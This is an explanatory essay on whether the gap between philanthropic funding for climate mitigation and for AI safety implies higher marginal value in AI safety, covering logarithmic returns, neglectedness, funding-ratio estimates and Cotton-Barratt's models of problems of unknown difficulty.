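# Logarithmic returns to funding and the gap between climate and AI safety philanthropy

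## The argument from funding ratios and the ideas behind it

Donors and advisers who want to prevent harm on a global scale often compare climate change mitigation, the effort to cut greenhouse gas emissions, with AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates that climate mitigation received roughly $9–15 billion in philanthropic giving in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. The funding ratio is annual philanthropic giving to climate mitigation divided by annual philanthropic giving to AI safety.

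In effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the ways of helping others that achieve most per dollar or per hour, people often reason from a ratio like this to a verdict on where the next donation should go. In full, the reasoning runs:

1. Climate mitigation receives R times as much money as AI safety.
2. Returns in both causes are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of funding adds the same amount of good.
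3. The two causes are equal in importance (the good that solving the whole problem would do) and in tractability (the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in money would solve).
4. Therefore the next dollar does R times as much good in AI safety as in climate mitigation.

If R is 20, a donor who gives $1,000 to AI safety does as much good as one who gives $20,000 to climate mitigation. The conclusion follows from the premises, as the algebra below shows.

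### Marginal value, diminishing returns, flow and stock

Step 4 concerns marginal value, the good done by the next dollar. This can be very different from average value, the total good done so far divided by the number of dollars spent. Suppose a family spends $1,000 sealing the doors and insulating the loft of a draughty old house, which cuts the heating bill by $300 a year. Another $1,000 spent on the coldest walls saves a further $100 a year, and $2,000 spent on new windows saves $100 more. The family has then spent $4,000 to save $500 a year, an average of 12.5 cents a year per dollar. Saving another $100 a year would cost a further $4,000, a return of only 2.5 cents a year per dollar. The insulation was worth buying, but knowing this doesn't help much in deciding whether to buy more.

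The same goes for causes. In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours credits climate policy and cheaper low-carbon technology with greatly improving the climate outlook. The policies of 2014 pointed to about 3.9°C of warming by 2100, and those of a decade later to about 2.7°C. That is a fine record, but it reflects total and average value, and the marginal value today could be either low or high.

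Marginal value usually falls as spending grows because people take the best opportunities first, as the family did with its loft. Economists call this diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours applies the idea to people, saying that, all else equal, the 100,000th person to work on an issue will probably have less impact than the 100th. The returns curve plots total good against total money. Its slope is the marginal value, so with diminishing returns the curve flattens to the right. Returns are logarithmic when each doubling of total spending adds the same amount of good. The family's savings follow this pattern from $1,000 onwards, rising by $100 with every doubling. Marginal value is then inversely proportional to the money already spent, so ten times the funding means a tenth of the marginal value.

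"Already spent" can refer to flow, the money spent in one year, or stock, the money spent over a field's whole history. Suppose two neighbours each set aside $500 for insulation this year, but one has put in $8,000 over the past decade and the other $1,000. Their flows are the same, but the second house has much better jobs left to do because the stock determines which jobs remain. If the insulation had to be replaced every year, only the flow would matter. Real causes mix the two, since a research result or a law can last for decades, while a monitoring programme needs money every year.

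The funding ratio compares flows, meaning annual spending. The scoring table in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* also rates a problem by its annual spending, but the explanation beside it, that the best opportunities go first as resources accumulate, is about stock, meaning total funding to date. The choice between the two can matter a good deal. If one field has received $10 billion a year for 20 years and another has received $500 million a year for five, their flows differ by a factor of 20 and their stocks by a factor of 80.

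### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Behind the argument lies a way of splitting up the quantity a donor wants to know. The 80,000 Hours framework and an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, both write the good done per extra dollar as a product of three factors:

good per extra dollar =
(good ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

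The factors, in order, are importance, tractability and neglectedness; 80,000 Hours calls the first two scale and solvability. Multiplying them gives good done per dollar. "% of problem solved" is the denominator of the first factor and the numerator of the second, so it cancels, and "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between the second and the third. This works only if tractability is a percentage divided by a percentage. 80,000 Hours at first scored solvability qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* records the switch to the present definition, the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve.

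Suppose, using invented numbers, that solving 1% of a problem is worth 1,000 units of good, that a 1% increase in funding solves 0.1% of the problem, and that the field receives $100 million a year. An extra dollar then increases funding by a millionth of a percent and does 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 units of good. If the field received $2 billion a year and the other two numbers stayed the same, an extra dollar would do a twentieth as much good.

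That "stayed as they were" is where the logarithm comes in. Write F for the money a cause receives, V for the good of solving the whole problem, and S(F) for the share of it solved at funding level F. Marginal value is V times the slope of S, and multiplying and dividing by F gives the three factors again:

marginal value = V × S′(F) = V × [F × S′(F)] × [1/F]

The middle bracket is tractability. The equation is an identity that holds for any smooth curve, and in general the middle bracket changes as F changes. If it instead equals a constant k at every level of funding, then S′(F) = k/F, and the only curves with that slope are S(F) = k ln F plus a constant. Doubling a field's funding then adds k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, whether the increase is from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Anyone who estimates tractability as a fixed property of a problem and then divides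 by its funding has therefore assumed logarithmic returns, perhaps without noticing. If V and k are the same for both causes, the marginal value in each is Vk/F, and dividing one by the other leaves the ratio of their funding, R, which is step 4.

The assumption that tractability does not depend on funding fails for some problems. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost of hauling it away is roughly proportional to the amount removed. If the pile fills 100 trucks, going from one truckload to two solves 1% of the problem, and going from ten to twenty solves 10%. Tractability per doubling has risen tenfold while neglectedness has fallen tenfold, so an extra dollar still removes the same amount of trash. Holding tractability fixed would wrongly imply that marginal value had fallen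 tenfold.

80,000 Hours states this assumption openly. It allows that returns might increase at very small scales, but considers diminishing returns the norm and judges that they "most likely diminish logarithmically". Its framework therefore assigns two points to each tenfold difference in annual spending, and users add these to the scores for scale and solvability. A twentyfold gap is worth about 2.6 points. 80,000 Hours treats a lead of three points or fewer as closer to a toss-up and claims reasonable confidence only at four points or more, which corresponds to a hundredfold difference in spending. So if only philanthropic money counted and the causes were otherwise equal, a funding ratio of 20 would not be enough to rank the less-funded cause higher with reasonable confidence under this rule of thumb.

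### Who reasons this way, and for what

80,000 Hours uses this reasoning to rank problems for people choosing a career, and asks what they should do "on the margin", given how the rest of society spends its resources. In 2024 it moved climate change out of its category of most pressing problems, partly because climate change was less neglected. It also cited the progress already made, and thought climate change much less likely than some other threats to cause human extinction. 80,000 Hours still wrote that climate change should get more resources than it does. These positions are consistent because a cause can deserve more money than it has even if the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

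80,000 Hours makes a bolder estimate in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, this time comparing AI with global health. It says work on AI risks is plausibly another 100 times as impactful, because they receive under 1% as much investment and because of their existential scale. Strictly logarithmic returns would give a factor above 100 from the funding difference alone, before counting scale, so the estimate looks more like a cautious judgement than the result of a formula. That would fit the framework article, where 80,000 Hours reports that its scores make some problems 10,000 times as effective to work on as others, but says it does not believe the real differences are so large.

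Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, uses the three factors to decide which causes to fund. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its announcement of the new name described the factors as proxies for cost-effectiveness and said that, all else equal, dollars go further in causes that receive less attention from others (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *Cause Selection*, an older Coefficient Giving guide, describes a search for causes that are strong on "some combination" of the three, which is much looser than multiplying them.

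Coefficient Giving's work on lead poisoning comes close to using the argument in its pure form. Lead causes around a million deaths a year, about as many as malaria or tuberculosis, but before 2024 it drew $10–15 million a year in philanthropy, less than 1% of what either disease received. Coefficient Giving also had evidence of tractability, such as a fall of roughly 30% in blood lead levels in Bangladesh after the authorities acted on contaminated turmeric. A donor can therefore check step 3 for lead, at least roughly. For climate change and AI safety, nobody has a common count of deaths to start from, and the equality in step 3 is a supposition.

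Coefficient Giving has used the funding ratio to encourage other donors to fund AI safety. In an October 2025 article, it gave them four reasons to do so and used the comparison with climate to support one of them. It concluded only that more money for known opportunities is "still very impactful", without claiming that it is 20 times as impactful. The article also says that the grantmaker can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, but that comparison is between AI safety grants and has no bearing on climate.

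Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the organisation now puts more emphasis on importance and neglectedness than on tractability, because windows of opportunity open and close unexpectedly and causes that looked intractable have turned out to be tractable. This is a sensible response to poor forecasts. It also brings the method closer to the bare argument from funding ratios, because the less a funder trusts its estimates of tractability, the more its ranking of causes depends on funding levels.

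### Where the argument can fail

The size of the gap depends on which money one counts. 80,000 Hours cites $1.265 trillion a year in total climate finance, on the order of a hundred times the philanthropic figure, but a comparison that uses this number also has to include company and government spending on AI safety. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to back-of-the-envelope calculations with the three factors, similarly warns against defining a problem broadly when estimating its importance and narrowly when adding up its funding. The gap is also changing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million of AI safety giving by Coefficient Giving in 2025 and expects $1 billion from it in 2026.

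The argument also depends on the shape of the returns curve. If marginal value falls more slowly than funding rises, a twentyfold funding gap implies less than a twentyfold difference in marginal value, and if it falls faster, the difference is greater. Returns may even increase for a while. Donny Feng, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that network effects, large upfront costs and learning give many fields an S-shaped curve, and that solar power, at about 7% of the world's electricity, is only at the start of the steep part. On that part of the curve, more money raises the value of the next dollar, which reverses the usual inference that more funding means lower marginal value. But Feng's example concerns hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in energy projects, and it is much less clear that grants to climate charities follow the same curve.

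Finally, the two causes may have different return curves. If V and k differ, the next dollar in AI safety does R × (V × k for AI safety) ÷ (V × k for climate) times as much good as the next dollar in climate mitigation. At a ratio of 20, AI safety's advantage disappears if V × k is 20 times as large for climate. Funding levels may themselves be evidence of such a difference. If donors as a group moved money until the next dollar did equal good in every cause, then under logarithmic returns they would fund each cause in proportion to its V × k. A twentyfold funding gap would then reflect a twentyfold difference in V × k, and donors would do no more good by switching.

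A low level of funding can also mean that donors looked and found nothing worth funding. One commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* had investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause but gave up on it because they found no organisation to fund. 80,000 Hours accepts the general point and considers neglectedness a good proxy only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, which it thinks are common. Coefficient Giving also thinks they are common, because most donors choose causes from personal passion or experience, philanthropy has no shared measure of success, and nothing in it directs money towards the grants that worked. These are good reasons to doubt that donors have equalised returns across causes. But they apply to climate giving as much as to AI safety, and someone still has to estimate V and k for each cause directly.

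## How much more philanthropy gives to climate than to AI safety

One can defend values of the funding ratio R from about 3 to several hundred, depending on the year and on whose money one counts. The range is this wide even though R looks like the easiest quantity in the argument to pin down, since it depends on financial accounts and not on judgements about how solvable a problem is.

### The climate total

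The usual estimates of climate giving come from ClimateWorks, a foundation. Its *Funding trends 2026* puts giving to mitigation in 2024 at $11.7–18.4 billion, or about 2.1% of all philanthropy worldwide. The share had never been above 2% before. Foundations gave $6 billion of this, ClimateWorks president Helen Mountford said in a published conversation with the head of the Packard Foundation. That is 30% more than in 2023 and over twice the 2020 figure, according to *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026). Clean electricity received $840 million.

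Individuals gave the other $5.7–12.4 billion, a much less certain figure. *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik et al., 2024) explains that ClimateWorks builds the foundation figure from the records of more than 90 large climate funders, along with tax filings and foundations' websites. For individuals, it relies on market research by two consultancies, which estimated about $10.5 billion for 2023. After its own checks, ClimateWorks replaced that estimate with a range of $5–11 billion. Nearly all the uncertainty in the overall range therefore comes from individual donors.

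Even the estimates of foundation giving change between editions. *Funding trends 2021* (Desanlis, Matsumae and colleagues, 2021) estimated that foundations gave at least $1.9 billion in 2020, and three years later Esmaeili and colleagues put the figure for the same year at $2.3 billion. A difference of about a fifth hardly matters to an argument about ratios of 20 or 100.

No full count exists yet for any year after 2024. Menon sees early signs that giving held firm or rose in 2025. The signals for 2026 are mixed. SEJ's *An Influx of Climate Cash* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes many philanthropists as backing away from climate, while Michael Bloomberg announced $590 million in new environmental commitments within a few days.

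### The AI safety total

Nobody publishes a comparable series for AI safety. The fullest list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, regularly updated by Manifund, a website where people post projects for donors to fund. The 1 November 2026 version covers 13 funders. Many of the amounts are Manifund's best guesses from public information, and the figures for 2026 are based on very different kinds of evidence.

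| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Funder's own plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate; over $130m in preparation in June, no grant list yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes together |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Plan; over $60m raised by August |
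| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own estimate for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate; no amounts public |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Projection from about $9m by November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | €50m over three to seven years |
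| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Projection from about $7m by November |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Mostly the remaining money of its predecessor |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so the answer depends heavily on how one counts its giving. There are at least four possible figures for 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says its technical AI safety team gave $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. Its main AI fund lists $324 million in grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations). Manifund reaches $409 million by adding to the main AI fund $85 million from a fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, though some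 of that $85 million may have gone to work outside AI.

### The ratios

Dividing ClimateWorks' totals by Manifund's gives these funding ratios:

| | AI safety, 2025 ($566m) | AI safety, expected 2026 ($1,852m) |
|---|---|---|
| All climate philanthropy, 2024 ($11.7–18.4bn) | 21–33 | 6–10 |
| Climate foundations only, 2024 ($6bn) | 11 | 3 |

The foundation-only ratios probably compare more similar kinds of giving. Manifund's list consists of institutions that make or direct grants and leaves out most people who donate to AI safety charities on their own, while the upper climate figure includes all individual donors. The AI safety figure still includes some individual giving, because Longview advises wealthy individuals and Astralis pools their money. Esmaeili and colleagues estimate that very large individual gifts to climate totaled $215 million to $1.9 billion in 2023. Adding a similar amount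 to the $6 billion from foundations gives ratios of 11–14 for 2025 and 3–4 for 2026.

The climate and AI safety figures cover different years, which matters because AI safety funding is growing so fast. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million in total. Longview directed roughly $30 million or less, and the Long-Term Future Fund, the predecessor of the Transformative AI Fund, gave $5–6 million. These add up to a partial total of about $245 million, which puts the 2024 ratio of climate to AI safety philanthropy at 48–75. Allowing another $50 million for funders with no 2024 figure lowers the ratio to 40–62.

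This is well above the ratio of about 20 in Coefficient Giving's 2025 appeal to other funders. That article puts climate giving at $9–15 billion, so a ratio of 20 implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024. The article presumably counts money that these four funders' figures leave out, such as AI policy grants, but the difference is large enough that 20 is only a rough estimate.

The mismatch probably matters less for 2025. If climate giving stayed level, the ratio of climate to AI safety giving is 21–33, and if climate giving grew by 20%, as it did in 2023, the ratio is 25–39. For 2026, both figures are forecasts. If climate giving fell by a third from its 2024 level, the ratio would be 4–7.

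### How firm the AI safety figures are

Double counting is a small problem. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. Several donors and funds contribute to Lightcone Commons. Removing BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons from the table would lower the 2026 total by only $64 million and leave the ratio at about 7–10.

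Biosecurity is a similar case. In the bulletin, Manifund describes Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as an allocation to "catastrophic risks", which would normally include pandemics. But in its own September 2026 post, Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI work and lists biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. Even if the $1 billion did include that $150 million, the ratio for 2026 would rise only to 7–11.

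The two sides also record grants differently, which matters more. ClimateWorks counts money in the year it reaches the field, so a $50 million gift spread over ten years counts as $5 million a year. Coefficient Giving reports commitments. Its recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. By ClimateWorks' method, these two grants would add about $58 million in their first year instead of $138 million. If half of Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments are paid out in later years, the ratio becomes 9–14, or a little less after adding payments on older grants.

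Some of the 2026 total consists of targets that funders may not meet. Longview's $200 million comes from a page it has taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum that also covers animal welfare and other causes. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by November, and that programme includes bio-resilience and the effects of AI on young people. Without these three funders and Astralis, the 2026 total drops to $1.2 billion and the ratio rises to 10–15. Only a much larger shortfall, including at Coefficient Giving, would return the ratio to its 2025 level.

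The ratio depends most on how AI safety is defined. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts its model of future funding from a baseline of $0.22 billion for "strict" AI safety in 2025. That baseline gives a ratio of 53–84 for all climate philanthropy and 27 for foundations. It is lower than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving alone reports for the year, so it only makes sense under a much narrower definition. That definition might include only technical research, since Coefficient Giving's technical team gave $157 million.

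But a donor who excludes policy, advocacy and fieldbuilding from AI safety should exclude them from climate too, or the gap will look bigger than it is. In Esmaeili and colleagues' figures for 2019–2023, public engagement, governance and legal work, and core support and capacity-building made up about $1.1 billion a year, a third of the $3.3 billion average. Removing the same share from the $6 billion for 2024 lowers the foundation-only ratio from 27 to about 18.

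### Where ratios of a hundred or more come from

Ratios above 100 were accurate in the 2010s. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a post for grant seekers, puts total AI safety spending in 2017 at about $9 million, citing the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Foundations gave $1.7 billion to climate mitigation in 2019, which suggests a ratio of about 190. Foundations and individuals together gave $5–9 billion that year, which would put the ratio between 560 and 1,000.

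The $9 million figure doesn't quite match the original source. The Centre for Effective Altruism published its estimates on 1 February 2017, and AI Impacts (2017), a research group, reposted them later that month. Both versions give $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015, $6.56 million for 2016 and a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017, which they call "a very loose guess". Replacing $9 million with $10.5 million lowers the ratio from about 190 to about 160. Unlike Manifund's numbers, these are budgets rather than grants, and they include safety researchers at companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at a rough cost of $300,000 each. Counting only philanthropy would have given a smaller total and therefore a higher ratio.

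Same-year figures exist for 2015. Desanlis and colleagues put foundation giving to climate mitigation at nearly $900 million that year, about 270 times the $3.28 million for AI safety. Foundation giving to climate then grew almost sevenfold, to $6 billion in 2024, while the AI safety total grew about 170-fold by 2025, allowing for the change in what it includes. The ratio therefore fell from about 270 to 11. A ratio of 100 or more for philanthropy now relies on old data or on a definition of AI safety even narrower than Chuzeville's.

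### Which money belongs in the formula

All of these ratios count philanthropic money, but the formula for marginal value doesn't specify whose money to include in F, the money a cause receives. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, offers a way to decide by separating three things people mean when they call a cause neglected: that extra resources would allow more promising projects to go ahead, that they care about the cause much more than the rest of society does, and that few people work on it or little money goes to it now. Only the first directly describes what a donation would achieve. The other two are easier to measure, but Oesterheld thinks they matter only as proxies for the first.

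This suggests that money belongs in F to the extent that it pays for things the next donor would otherwise have funded, regardless of whether it came from a foundation, a ministry or a bank.

#### Governments and companies

Clean energy investment reached $2.2 trillion in 2025, according to Menon and Dooley. That is about 3,900 times the $566 million of AI safety philanthropy in the same year. A fair comparison would also count company and government spending on AI safety. For the ratio to fall to 33, AI safety would need about $67 billion a year from all sources, more than 100 times its philanthropic total. At $5 billion a year, the ratio would be 440.

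By Oesterheld's standard, however, most of the $2.2 trillion shouldn't count in full. When an investor builds a solar farm for profit, a charity can still campaign for a better electricity grid, and the solar farm may make that campaign more valuable. Climate foundations often describe their job as drawing in private and public money, so that money is partly a result of their grants rather than a substitute for them. But each solar farm also shrinks the remaining problem, and a boom in cheap solar power leaves less for a clean electricity campaign to achieve. The right weight for this money is above zero but well below one, and it varies by type of grant.

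Company spending on AI safety is a closer substitute for grants, because a researcher at an AI company may do work that a non-profit would otherwise have asked a donor to fund. But a dollar of company spending may use up far fewer opportunities than a dollar of grants, since the same person can cost about ten times as much at a company. The Centre for Effective Altruism's post describes several researchers who moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised total spending but may have had less effect on output.

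The bulletin's totals also leave out some money that would pass the test. Nvidia has committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million, with money from companies as well as philanthropists. Both are small compared with the 2026 total. The AI companies' own safety budgets are much bigger, but there is no good public figure for them.

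Public money can also move in the opposite direction from philanthropy. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that government pledges to help developing countries deal with climate change have fallen by more than 70% in 2026. Where foundations could take over abandoned projects, climate work has become more neglected for a donor's purposes, even if total philanthropic funding for it hasn't changed.

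#### One year or the whole history

The gap is different when measured by total giving over time instead of annual giving. Desanlis and colleagues report that climate foundations gave an average of about $1.3 billion a year over 2015–2020, or $7.8 billion in all. Esmaeili and colleagues report a further $12.4 billion for 2021–2023, and foundations gave another $6 billion in 2024, which brings the ten-year total to about $26 billion. If they gave $6 billion again in both 2025 and 2026, the total is now about $38 billion. For AI, Manifund's grants database, Trace, listed $3.5 billion in grants from more than 800 funders in November 2026, with grants going back to 2007.

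The ratio of these stocks is about 11, compared with 3 for the foundation-only flows in the last column of the ratio table. Including climate grants from before 2015 would raise it further. The stock ratio is larger because AI safety has received much of its money in the past two years, while climate foundations were already giving billions before that. For a donor who expects grants to have lasting effects, AI safety is therefore more neglected than it appears from the 2026 flows.

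Oesterheld points out that future funding matters too. If a large donor will fund a project next year anyway, paying for it now mainly makes it start earlier, however little the field has received so far.

#### Deliberate and accidental work

People often reduce emissions without meaning to. Mountford mentions delivery workers in Kenya whose take-home pay rose after they switched to electric two-wheelers, because they saved on fuel. In India, a philanthropic initiative helped a company combine orders for fans that use half as much electricity as standard models, and the fans' market share tripled. Climate philanthropy figures include the initiative but not the money households spent on the fans. Similarly, the Centre for Effective Altruism counted only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It left out mainstream computer science on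 verification, control, auditing and transparency, which might prove useful for safety but is hard to assess.

Work can fill a funding gap whatever its motive. If a computer scientist solves a verification problem for an aircraft manufacturer, an AI safety funder no longer needs to pay for the same result. Accidental work should therefore count to the extent that it replaces work donors would otherwise fund, and even small shares can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world spends $10 billion a year on general research into reliable software and AI, and 5% of it replaces AI safety grants. That adds $500 million to the 2025 AI safety total and cuts the ratio from 21–33 to 11–17. If 1% of clean energy investment also replaces climate grants, the climate side gains $22 billion and the ratio rises to 32–38. Nobody knows the real shares, and a donor who adjusts only one side can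 get almost any ratio.

The ratio also depends on whether climate giving includes adaptation, which means coping with climate change instead of preventing it. ClimateWorks (2025) tracks adaptation separately from mitigation and estimates that foundations gave $870 million to it in 2024. A donor who measures importance by all the harm that climate change will do, including harm that adaptation could prevent, should include this money. Doing so raises the 2025 ratio only slightly, to 22–34.

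For a donor choosing between a climate charity and an AI safety charity, philanthropic totals are a reasonable starting point, because other donors are the most likely to have already funded the same projects. The first thing to add on the AI side is companies' safety research, which would lower the ratio. On the climate side, the obvious addition is government grants for advocacy, policy work and early-stage technology. Total clean energy investment is the worst choice, because it gives the largest ratio but consists mostly of things no donor would have funded.

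Even a perfect count of funding would not show whether a given sum is large or small for the problem it is meant to solve. One commenter on *A cause can be too neglected*, by saulius (2020), suggests that climate change may still be relatively neglected if the problem is even bigger than the resources that have gone into it. Oesterheld notes more generally that the curves linking past spending to marginal value can differ in scale and shape. For example, ten billion dollars might fund all the good projects in one field but only a small fraction of them in another.

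## Where the logarithmic assumption comes from

The case for a logarithmic returns curve is mostly theoretical. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived it in 2014 in two ways, once for a single problem of unknown difficulty and once for a field of many separate problems. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) traces a "law of logarithmic returns" back to Nicholas Rescher's 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. A third derivation starts from the whole range of projects a funder could pay for and gives a logarithm only in a special case.

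### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt is interested in problems like building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows the cost even to the nearest factor of ten. Giving a laptop to every child would also be hard, but a planner could estimate the cost fairly well. He reduces a problem of uncertain cost to one number, its difficulty D, which is the amount of spending that solves it completely, and he assumes that spending any less achieves nothing.

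A funder who doesn't know D can still assign probabilities to its possible values. Suppose D lies somewhere between a and b, and the funder spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling within the range is equally likely to contain D. The chance that a total of x dollars is enough is then the share of the range that x covers on that scale:

chance of success = ln(x/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

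If the range runs from $10 million to $100 billion, the top is 10,000 times the bottom. Since ln 10,000 is about 9.21, each doubling of spending adds 0.693 ÷ 9.21, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion adds as much as going from $10 million to $20 million, but costs a thousand times as much. The constant k in the marginal value formula Vk/F is 1 ÷ 9.21, or about 0.11. An extra $1 million therefore raises the chance of success by about 0.11 percentage points when total spending is $100 million, and by about 0.011 points when it is $1 billion.

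A logarithmic scale represents ignorance about a problem's difficulty better than a linear one. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for real ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. Spreading the probability logarithmically from $10 million to $100 billion passes this test, with 25% in each tenfold range. Spreading it evenly over the dollars would put 90% above $10 billion, which implies already having a good idea of the order of magnitude.

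He treats flat beliefs as an approximation. A more realistic curve would have a hump in the middle, but he estimates that over the central range the flat version is never wrong by much more than a factor of 2. That looks about right. A bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on $1 billion and just wide enough to pass the 30% test, gives 3.4 percentage points for the doubling from $10 million, 9.2 points for the one from $1 billion and 6.2 points for the one from $10 billion. But errors of this size can add up when two funding levels are compared. Between $10 million and $1 billion, the chance gained per dollar falls about 37-fold on the bell curve and 100-fold on the flat one.

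#### After money has failed to solve the problem

If the funder has spent $1 billion without success, D must be above $1 billion, so the funder discards the lower half of the range and scales up the probabilities in the upper half. The top of the range is now 100 times the bottom, and ln 100 is about 4.61, so the chance that the next doubling succeeds is 0.693 ÷ 4.61, or about 15%. That is twice the original 7.5%, because the funder had given a 50% chance to D being above $1 billion. If spending reaches $10 billion without success, the next doubling has a 30% chance of succeeding.

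This changes how fast marginal value falls. After z dollars without success, the chance that one more dollar solves the problem is 1 ÷ (z × ln(b/z)). Between $1 billion and $10 billion, this falls by a factor of 5, where the simple rule would give 10. Donors usually compare problems that are still unsolved, so they need the version that takes failure into account. Beyond about $37 billion, the chance per dollar starts to rise, because the model assumes the problem will be solved by the time spending reaches $100 billion. That rise results from the sharp upper limit and isn't a reason to give.

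A Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit, removes the problem. If D follows one with shape parameter s, the chance that the next dollar succeeds after z dollars have failed is s/z. Ten times as much failed spending therefore reduces the chance to exactly a tenth. Cotton-Barratt arrives at this distribution for someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem except that z dollars have not solved it. He credits the idea to Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how they used it to predict when people will have a clear idea of how much work remains before artificial general intelligence.

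The Pareto version has its own drawbacks. It implies that every problem is solvable and that there is always some chance of success in the next minute, even when researchers can see that they are years away. It also requires a value for s, which Cotton-Barratt thinks is harder to judge by introspection than a plausible upper limit on difficulty.

Neither distribution captures the ambiguity of failure, which may mean that the approach is unsound or that the problem is hard. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who pays to think up approaches and then works on them without knowing which are sound or whether the problem is easy or hard. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem is as likely to be easy as hard. Under Wu's formulas, the chance that the first approach is sound has fallen to 41% by the time the solver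 sets it aside. After the solver has tried a second approach for just as long without success, that chance rises to 43%, because the problem now seems more likely to be hard and the first failure is therefore weaker evidence against the first approach. The best strategy is then to return to the first approach and work on both.

A flawed approach fails however easy the problem is. A funder who spends $1 billion on a flawed approach may therefore have learned little about what a better one would cost, and ruling out the lower half of the range of possible costs would be a mistake.

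### From a chance of success to the value of a dollar

If other people will keep funding work on a problem, an extra dollar mainly makes the solution come sooner. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, bases his estimate on this. If a field is spending A dollars a year when it finds the solution, one extra dollar moves that date forward by 1/A of a year. If having the solution is worth B a year, the extra dollar is worth B/A.

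To turn this into an estimate for today, Cotton-Barratt assumes that annual spending grows at a constant rate, that other funders don't react to the extra dollar, and that difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the total spent so far, z, and an upper limit, y. If p is the chance of success before y, and A is now today's annual spending, the result is approximately:

good per extra dollar = B × [p ÷ ln(y/z)] × [1/A]

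These are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce them, and he takes the match as some evidence that the three-factor method is sound. In his example, fusion research receives $5 billion a year, success would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and there is a 50% chance of success before total spending reaches 100 times its current level. Each extra dollar is then worth about $22.

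The formula also helps in choosing whether to compare fields by annual spending (flow) or total spending to date (stock). Annual spending determines neglectedness here, while the total appears only inside the logarithm, where it matters much less. Cotton-Barratt gets a different formula, with the total z in place of A, for a funder who pays for all the work alone and is deciding whether to spend a dollar now or in a year. Most donors to climate or AI safety join a field that others also fund, which is a reason to compare annual figures. But today's spending is a good guide only if growth is steady, and a constant growth rate misses jumps like the expected tripling of AI safety grants between 2025 and 2026. A field that will have much more money by the time it finds a solution is less neglected than its current budget suggests.

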